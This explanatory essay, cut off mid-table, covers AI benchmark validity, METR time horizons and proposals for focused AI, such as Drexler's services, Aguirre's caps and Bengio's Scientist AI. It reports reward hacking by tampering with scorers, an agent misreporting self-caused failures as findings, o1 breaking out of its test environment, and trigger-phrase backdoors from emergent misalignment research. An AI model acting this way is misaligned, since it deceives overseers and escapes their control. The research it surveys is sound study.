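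The marking of a test may be wrong. If 5 percent of the answers in the key are mistaken, a perfect model scores about 95 percent, and a model that scores 99 has probably had access to the key. Marking can also penalise a model for its formatting rather than for the skill being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a special format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Scores also vary by chance. A model that can solve 80 percent of all questions of a certain kind will usually score between 72 and 88 on a random 100 of them, so a three-point lead on such a test is very weak evidence that one model is better.

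A test's questions may not represent the task it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. At least 27 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed relied to some extent on questions chosen because they were easy to get.

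Finally, the task may not represent the ability it is meant to measure. One benchmark in the review tests "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have their own beliefs, by asking what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. A model could do well by keeping track of who was present when something was said, which is useful but much less than most people mean by understanding other minds.

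Kearns proposes combining many imperfect tests, since policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any one maths benchmark. This works when the tests' errors are independent. If each of 16 tests is off by about 8 points at random, their average is off by only about 2. But if leaked questions add 8 points to all 16 scores, the average is also 8 points too high.

Kearns fits a statistical model to the combined scores that treats each score as the result of underlying abilities plus measurement error. In this model, an AI model's size affects its scores only through those abilities. Kearns then used the estimated abilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis, and the predictions were more accurate than those of a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This is a good check because a real ability should also affect scores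 on tests not used to estimate it. However, it can't detect a flaw that all the tests share, since scores on one leaked benchmark may predict scores on another very well.

### Misleading passes and misleading failures

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, looks for errors that make an AI agent's test score too high or too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. The staff also look for spurious failures and check that the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

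A model that runs out of tokens can look as if it lacks an ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models some of Epoch AI's own work, including a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Test conditions also affected GPT-6 Astra's own ARC-AGI-3 score, which was far higher with the adapter that preserved its reasoning.

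The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines are often unfair in this way. He suggested that researchers put both under the same constraints before deciding that a machine lacks a human ability. For example, they could give people the same fixed list of labels that an image classifier has to choose from.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes that come from treating people as the standard. One is to blame a failure on a missing ability when something else caused it, such as an awkwardly posed question. The other is to dismiss a success because the machine used a method people don't use. By this reasoning, a model that adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit really can add.

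When it is unclear whether an unfamiliar method really does the task or is a shortcut that happens to work on the test, the best way to find out is to change the questions. A shortcut such as "the longest option is usually right" stops working when someone rewrites the options, but a method of adding should work on any numbers in its range.

The purpose of a test determines how much effort to put into finding the right conditions. A regulator who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon wants to know the most it can do with the best tools and instructions. An office manager wants to know how it will ordinarily handle a hurried request. The same score can understate the model's best performance and overstate its everyday performance.

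### ADELE: rating the demands of each question

An average score doesn't say why a system failed or whether it will succeed at something new. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a method, ADELE, that is meant to do both. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write a rubric for each of 18 demands that a question can make, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular subject.
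2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question in a large set of existing benchmarks, from level 0 upwards on each scale.
3. The systems answer the questions. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. A separate program, called an assessor, learns to predict from the demand levels whether a given system will get a new question right. It also takes into account how hard the answer is to guess.

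Suppose a tax question demands level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning, and a system has level 3 knowledge and level 5 reasoning. The system will probably fail, and its profile shows that the reason is a lack of knowledge. More time to think won't help much, but access to the tax code might.

Most statistical methods, including the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate a test's difficulty from which systems do badly on it. ADELE rates difficulty from the question itself, so a level 4 question stays at level 4 even when every new model can answer it. The ratings also help check construct validity. If a "reasoning" benchmark mostly contains questions that need little reasoning but a lot of obscure knowledge, its scores mostly measure knowledge. If all its questions need the same level of reasoning, it can't distinguish a good reasoner from a very good one.

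Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop ADELE, has reported that ADELE correctly predicts success or failure about 88 percent of the time for models such as GPT-4o. How good this is depends on how often the model succeeds, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80 percent of questions right would be correct 80 percent of the time. Predicting performance on unfamiliar kinds of task is harder, and the paper reports that the assessor does this well too.

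The rubrics describe demands that make sense to people. This makes the explanations easy to understand, but it may also hide some causes of failure. For example, a person writing a rubric for arithmetic probably wouldn't think of how models split long numbers into chunks, which may be why models misalign digits.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in hours of human work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and the model is usually several times faster than the person.

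Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it, typically about four times in all, and averages the successful times. It uses a geometric mean, so that one hour and four hours average out at two. For 29 percent of the tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its record of successes and failures:

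$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

- $t$ is the time a person needs for the task.
- $p$ is the model's probability of success, so $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success.
- $\alpha$ reflects how good the model is overall.
- $\beta$ determines how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer.

When $p$ is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Suppose a model's 50 percent horizon is 64 minutes and $\beta$ is about 0.69, so its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are even at 64 minutes, 2 to 1 at 32 minutes and 4 to 1 at 16 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 percent, so the model's 80 percent horizon is 16 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

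Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50 percent horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its set contained relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The same model's 80 percent horizon is still below that limit, at 4 hours according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

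METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title is a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

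Nguyen and Fithian also find that equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks may explain some of the early progress on METR's chart.

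A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for a day and a half. METR's professionals come to each task without background, as a new employee or freelancer would, and someone who knew the project could be much faster. The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

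In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the chart. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that a program must be able to score every answer, no task involves working with others, and few tasks penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read the hours literally but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, since a model that goes from 4-minute to 12-hour tasks in three years has clearly become much better at something.

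### Do narrow measures avoid the problem?

Kelly's preference for focused machines suggests measuring one job at a time and not giving the result a grand name. This helps most when the measure comes from the job itself. Waymo's injury crashes per mile, for example, measure safe driving more directly than a written driving test would. But a crash rate from ordinary trips is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare events, such as the freeway closure that some of them drove into.

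OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures for the company's own research. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They also completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours in October. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures would put the 50 percent horizon at about two hours, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for a single model in February.

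Part of that difference comes from who is doing the work. OpenAI's figures are for work that its staff already understand, and Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. But Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80 percent horizon are 33 times too long for work at OpenAI and 41 times too long for work at Google. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference in speed, the estimates are still three or four times too long. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the benchmark figures are extrapolations.

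OpenAI's average also covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These three numbers would be more useful than any overall horizon to a manager deciding which tasks to give to agents.

Even a fairly narrow test can mislead. In biology, for example, leading models were outscoring experts by 2025 on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. On one, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged about 22 percent. Such results raised fears that a chatbot could teach a beginner to make a virus.

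*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. (This is not the Hong who tested models on Epoch AI's work.) The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

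| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Some results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. An analysis the researchers added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the result is also consistent with no effect.

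The written tests could be valid measures of what models know but still poor predictors of what a beginner can do with a model's help. The beginner has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out the procedure by hand. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

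The trial tested people using models from mid-2025, and newer models or more practised users might do better. A regulator should not treat either the trial or the written scores as proof of whether AI can help.

### The bias towards tasks that are easy to score

Benchmark creators need to mark thousands of answers quickly and cheaply, so they prefer tasks with answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress, also requires such tasks. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. A program that checks whether code works is therefore useful for both testing and training models, but no such program exists for checking whether a research question is promising.

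*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that AI advanced most in 2025 on complex problems with easily verified answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, the best score rose from about 10 to about 25 percent in less than a year.

AI seems to lag on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than relying on automatic scoring.

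Epoch AI found the same pattern when it tested models on its own work. The best models met 65 percent of the standards it sets for its employees' work, and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, despite having plenty of examples to copy. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

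There are possible explanations other than training. Judgement may be harder, and human assessors may be stricter than a program, particularly about taste. There is also some evidence that progress carries over to work that can't easily be checked against an answer key. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on its two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, although research at an AI company includes a lot of coding.

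Even if some progress carries over to untested tasks, scores can overstate the overall gain. Suppose a program can check half of a job's tasks, and a new model improves from 60 to 90 percent on those and from 40 to 50 percent on the rest. A benchmark that covers only the checkable half shows a gain of 30 points, but the gain across the whole job is 20. The practical benefit could be smaller still if a person has to redo everything whenever one part is wrong.

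Measurability is at least partly a quality of the tasks that developers find easiest to train on, though Kelly treats it as a quality of the machines people want. A machine may therefore look focused because its makers could score only some parts of a job. Employers can assess the other parts by trying the machine on their own work and having the staff who would use the results grade them. After doing this, Epoch AI handed part of its basic chart-making to AI, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

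## Can AI be kept to focused tasks, and would that be safer?

Developers can keep AI to focused tasks to some extent. Doing so would help most against loss of control, because a system that can only predict protein structures cannot plan an escape from its owners. It would help much less against misuse, because people can still do harm with a system specialized in a dangerous subject. Limiting a system to one task is also hard, since most specialized systems now start as general-purpose models and keep abilities that their task doesn't need.

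### Many services in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which machines can collectively do everything an AGI could, although no single machine has general intelligence. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, calls this "comprehensive AI services". A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Developing new services is itself a service. If no existing service can do a customer's job, the development services build and test one that can.

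AI research consists of separate jobs, such as designing chips and searching for better network designs, and machines could take these over one at a time. Drexler thinks AI could improve just as fast this way as through a single agent (a system that acts in the world to achieve goals) that rewrites itself, which is how many earlier writers had expected superintelligence to arise. The products of this research need not learn or change while people use them. A translation program, for example, doesn't contain the system that trained it, and its makers can test each new version before they release it.

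Drexler gives several reasons to expect this arrangement to be safer. Gathering power or resisting shutdown would only hinder a system that has to deliver one result by a deadline. Engineers can test each component separately and control what information it receives and how long it keeps that information. They can also have independent systems check each other's work.

These services have focused tasks but may have very broad knowledge. A good translator has to know something about medicine, law and cooking, because people write about all of them. A general-purpose model can therefore fit Drexler's idea of focus, as long as its owners use it only for bounded jobs.

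A single language model can now converse, write programs and answer medical questions, contrary to Drexler's expectation that developers would combine specialised components. He doubted that training one system on radically different tasks would have a compelling advantage. Using one model for many tasks also weakens the case for relying on independent checks, because the systems a company uses to translate, write programs and review both kinds of work may all run on the same model.

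### Barring a combination of properties

Drexler thinks there is little practical reason to build AGI agents, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks companies and governments have strong reasons to build them, and wants the law to intervene. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaGo was highly capable, but both are narrow. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties would need careful management. He would bar developers from building systems with all three, at least until they can show that such systems are controllable.

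The proposal has four main parts:

1. Developers of large models report how much computation they use to train and run them.
2. Governments cap that computation, initially at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in total for any model and $10^{20}$ operations per second when it runs.
3. Developers of systems with all three properties face strict liability, which means that they pay for any harm even if nobody can prove negligence. They can avoid this by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
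4. Regulators license systems, with stricter requirements for more capable ones.

Aguirre argues that governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the necessary chips. The chips could have locks, like those that disable a stolen phone, and would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission to use them.

Aguirre accepts that the caps would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs $10^{27}$ operations today would need about $10^{25}$ in five years, because $2.5^5$ is roughly 98. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would apply to more and more ordinary computers.

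Liability targets the danger more directly, but courts would have to decide what counts as general. Capability, generality and autonomy may also be hard to keep apart. Aguirre notes that developers who push hard on one tend to increase the others, and that an extremely capable and general system might be easy to make autonomous.

### General knowledge without goals

A narrow system can still pursue goals, as a chess program does when it chooses moves to win. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build the reverse, a system with general knowledge and no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "Scientist AI".

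| | Pursues goals | Does not pursue goals |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Chess program, self-driving car | Program that predicts protein structures |
| General | Language model that carries out long tasks with tools | Scientist AI (proposed) |

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals, and the means to act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Narrow AI limits intelligence. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

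It would combine a "world model", which proposes theories that could explain the evidence, with an "inference machine", which uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. Suppose a farmer asks whether a fungicide will save a dying crop. The system assigns a 70 percent chance to a fungus being the cause, in which case the fungicide works 90 percent of the time. It assigns 30 percent to drought, in which case the crop recovers only 10 percent of the time. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 percent. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 90 percent. Including less likely theories matters for safety because a plausible one might predict that an action would be disastrous.

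A forecaster can still influence the world. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accurate predictions could learn to make them come true in this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, argues formally that training can avoid this. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, says in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which nothing in the training encourages. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous system this way is extremely small.

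The argument depends on those conditions, and it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be as capable as the agents it is meant to replace. A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries the system about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then carries out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate each answer's risk of harm and block those above a set threshold. But anyone who could run the system without the second copy would avoid this check.

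### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that "tools", which only give people information, will lose out to agents, which act for themselves, partly because waiting for people slows decisions down. If software takes ten seconds to recommend a decision and a person takes another ten to approve it, making the software infinitely fast would only halve the total time. Removing the person as well would make the decision almost instant. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams of people and programs, from around 2007, teams increasingly won because of their opponents' human errors.

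The essay's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard problem. It can also do anything a tool can, by answering questions and taking no other action. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

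A related worry is that following a tool's advice could turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case in which someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The market has so far developed as the essay predicted. Companies now sell language models as agents, and OpenAI uses agents for much of its own research. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a book about the dangers of AI, points out that customers want agents and cites a case where OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Once developers have trained a system to get things done, it is hard to limit it to answering questions.

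But this objection applies mainly to passive systems, and much less to narrow ones. A self-driving car is a narrow system that is also an agent, and it is better than a navigation app for the reason the essay gives, since passengers want to arrive rather than receive directions. Drexler also allows services to be agents if their tasks are bounded. The objection is therefore mainly a problem for Scientist AI and for any plan that requires a person to approve every step.

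It is also a prediction about what people will buy under existing incentives, which governments can change. The strict liability Aguirre proposes would make a general agent more expensive to sell, so a slower tool might be more profitable. Drexler adds that speed matters less for major strategic decisions, where people have time to weigh advice. That is plausible for a government planning its energy supply, but not for a trading firm whose competitors act in milliseconds.

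### When bounded parts make an unbounded whole

Even if every service is bounded, a combination of them may not be. Suppose one service finds business opportunities, another writes software and a third makes payments. A short program could connect them, give the combined system the open-ended goal of making as much money as possible, and feed the results of each round into the next.

Drexler recognises this danger, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also expects advanced services to make AGI agents easier to build, and thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow agents might collude.

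Aguirre would also combine narrow components into larger systems that people can monitor and understand. The components would exchange messages that people can read, even where another format would be more efficient. Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion by using diverse systems and limiting how they communicate.

These precautions make sense for a company that designs the whole system, but they are much weaker when strangers can connect services that different companies sell. The payment firm in the example would see only a series of ordinary payments. Testing each service on its own would therefore miss the danger, so somebody would have to test the combination.

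### Specialists in dangerous subjects

Limiting an AI system to one subject also does little to protect the public when that subject is dangerous. A system that knew only virology might help someone make a virus, even though it could not run a company or break into a bank. The system would not need its own goals, because the user would supply them.

Aguirre mostly ties regulation to general capability, but adds in a note to the essay that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". The computation cap probably wouldn't cover such a system, since by Aguirre's figures AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

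Scientist AI has the same problem, because it could help someone design a biological weapon by answering questions truthfully. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say technical measures alone won't solve it.

### Training a narrow system from scratch

Focus can make AI safer only if developers can build narrow systems that are good enough to use. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether a small neural network can learn one difficult skill without learning anything else.

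Their task uses a string of 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches. Each switch controls its own four positions in the string. When one switch is on, the network has to say whether the number of ones in those four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all sixteen positions together. The researchers trained 40 networks in each of two ways:

| Training examples | Networks that learned the sixteen-position task |
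|---|---|
| The sixteen-position task only | 0 of 40 |
| The sixteen-position task and the four smaller tasks | 27 of 40 |

The networks trained only on the hard task had not learned it after 2 billion examples. Most of the successful networks needed no more than about 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of the hard task.

The smaller tasks probably help because they are steps towards the larger one. Suppose the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones. A network that has learned the smaller tasks can label them odd, even, odd and even. Two odd groups make an even total, so the answer is "even". Without the smaller tasks, a network has to find a pattern across sixteen positions at once.

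Some narrow skills may therefore require broader training, which could help explain why general-purpose models are so good at specialised work. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a vast collection of text. The extra training in their experiment was also closely related to the skill. A developer who knew the steps behind a real skill could teach only those, but nobody has a complete list for a skill like programming.

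### Cutting a narrow system out of a general one

Developers could instead train a general model and then remove what they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate odd-or-even tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first skill. A little more training often brought back part of the second. The two skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others.

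They got a cleaner result by first training the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed the connections of whole neurons towards zero. They could then remove more neurons without losing that skill, and they could no longer recover the other one.

The results were less encouraging in a real language model. The researchers removed parts of a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters to specialise it in the programming language Python. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. The model doesn't seem to have a separate set of Python neurons that a developer could keep.

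Cutting the model down was still more efficient than training a small one, either from scratch or to imitate a larger model. A company that wants a cheap Python assistant could reasonably do this. But Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the cut-down model could do, so the result doesn't show that it had lost any dangerous knowledge.

Whether developers can move one skill from a general model into a smaller system may depend on what general ability consists of. If a model's generality comes from many separate skills, this should in principle be possible. If it comes from a single method that the model applies to everything, a specialist as strong as the general model may need that whole method. Epoch AI has asked a similar question, whether models have one deep ability or many that developers have to develop separately, and the evidence on that is still weak.

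### Leaving knowledge out

It may be easier to keep a model from learning something than to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models learned less about that subject, with little loss of other abilities. They also withstood further training on the missing material for much longer than models with more conventional safeguards.

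Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is particularly useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model has learned something dangerous but refuses to discuss it, a user can often train the refusals away. It is harder to teach the model something it never learned.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user provides or that it finds with a search tool. Developers also have to identify the dangerous text in advance, which is difficult when the same facts help people make vaccines. The result is still a general-purpose model with a gap in one subject, so filtering addresses misuse in that subject but does little about autonomy or goals.

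### Narrow training with broad effects

The most common way to make a specialist is to train a general model further on one task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* that this training can change how a model behaves far outside the task. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

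On a selected set of eight such questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

To find the cause, the researchers also tried training on secure code, and on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Neither had this effect. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It then gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem.

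One explanation is that the model learns to play a character. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, and the human writing used to train models contains many such characters. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity that was linked to morally dubious characters and grew stronger after the harmful training. Strengthening this pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. Training an affected model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the damage.

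Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why some questions bring out much worse answers than others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helps to predict how it will answer that question afterwards. The training also shifted the model's activity in similar directions for its training examples and for the unrelated test questions, which would explain how the misalignment spreads. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

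These experiments used deliberately bad examples, so they don't suggest that ordinary medical or legal training makes a model hostile. But a company could include bad examples by accident, and might miss the resulting hostility if it tested the model only on its specialist task. A system trained only on code would not have this problem, because it would not have learned to produce opinions about humanity.

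### Three meanings of "focused"

People who recommend focused AI may mean that a system is limited in its abilities, in its training or in its permitted uses. These limits protect against different things:

| Focused in | Example | What this secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | A program that can only predict protein structures | It can't do other jobs, whoever controls it | Harm within its own subject, or as part of a larger system |
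| Training | A general model with further training on medical questions | Usually better or cheaper work on the task | Its other abilities remain, and its behaviour elsewhere may change |
| Permitted use | A general model that a bank allows to answer questions about accounts | The bank controls what it can reach and can change the rules quickly | Users who get round the rules, thieves who copy the model, and owners who relax the limits |

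A limit on ability gives the strongest protection against loss of control, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. Aguirre notes that the limit can also make a system worse at its job if the job, like driving, requires broad knowledge of the world.

Limited training protects people only if it limits what the model can do. Training from scratch on narrow data limits ability, and filtering training data does so to some extent. Further training of a general model mostly leaves its abilities in place, even though companies may sell the result as a specialist.

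Limits on permitted use are the easiest to impose, and they can be quite strong if the operator enforces them outside the model. A bank's assistant that has no connection to the payment system can't move money, even if it was trained extensively on banking. An instruction not to move money is much weaker, since the model may misinterpret it or a customer may get the model to ignore it.

A buyer can partly check which kind of focus a product has by removing its instructions and asking it to do something else. If the bank's assistant then writes a working computer program, only its permitted use was narrow. If it fails, the test is less conclusive, because a little more training might restore the ability, as it did in some of the networks that Michaud and colleagues cut down.

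## Should rules address general capability or particular competences?

Rules for AI need to address both general capability and particular competences, for different purposes. Tests of particular competences are the best guide to which safeguards a system needs, while measures of general capability help decide which systems to test. Regulators and companies already base rules on a system's intended use, its generality, one particular capability, or its overall level of capability. A rule tied to AGI in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI was in place for years but never took effect, and the companies appear to have dropped it in April 2026.

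### Intended use

Medical regulators approve a device for a stated use. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. It was the first such device able to give a screening result without a doctor also interpreting the picture. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it correctly flagged 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5 percent of the others. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. Doctors should not use it on some patients, such as those who have had eye surgery.

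The restriction to certain patients matters because the same accuracy can be good enough in one group and useless in another. If 100 of 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, the program would flag about 87 of them along with about 95 healthy patients, so nearly half of its referrals would be correct. Among 1,000 people without diabetes, perhaps one has similar damage, and the program would flag about 105 healthy people to find that one.

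The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, extends this approach to many other uses. A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, or if it is a safety component in certain products that already need outside checks, such as lifts. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

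Under the Act, a focused system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and does not profile people. A program that removes duplicate job applications would probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. Both programs are focused in Kelly's sense, but the Act treats them differently because only the ranking affects who gets the job.

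Rules about intended use fit general-purpose models badly, since their makers intend them for almost everything. To address this, the Act shifts responsibility, so a company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk system's maker. This works when someone deliberately makes a product out of the model, but less well when a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten.

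Medicine has the same gap. A company that sells a program for reading retinal scans has to prove that it works, but one that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims may not have to prove anything, even if thousands of people show the assistant their scans. The assistant may be better at the task, since general models have outperformed specialised medical tools in some comparisons, but nobody has had to measure how often it misses disease.

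### Generality

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models themselves, whatever people use them for. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition avoids most of the disputes about general intelligence because it doesn't refer to human ability or require a model to be especially good at any task.

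But "significant" and "wide range" are too vague for a company that has to know whether the law applies to it. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that put numbers on them:

| Computation used in training (arithmetic operations) | What follows |
|---|---|
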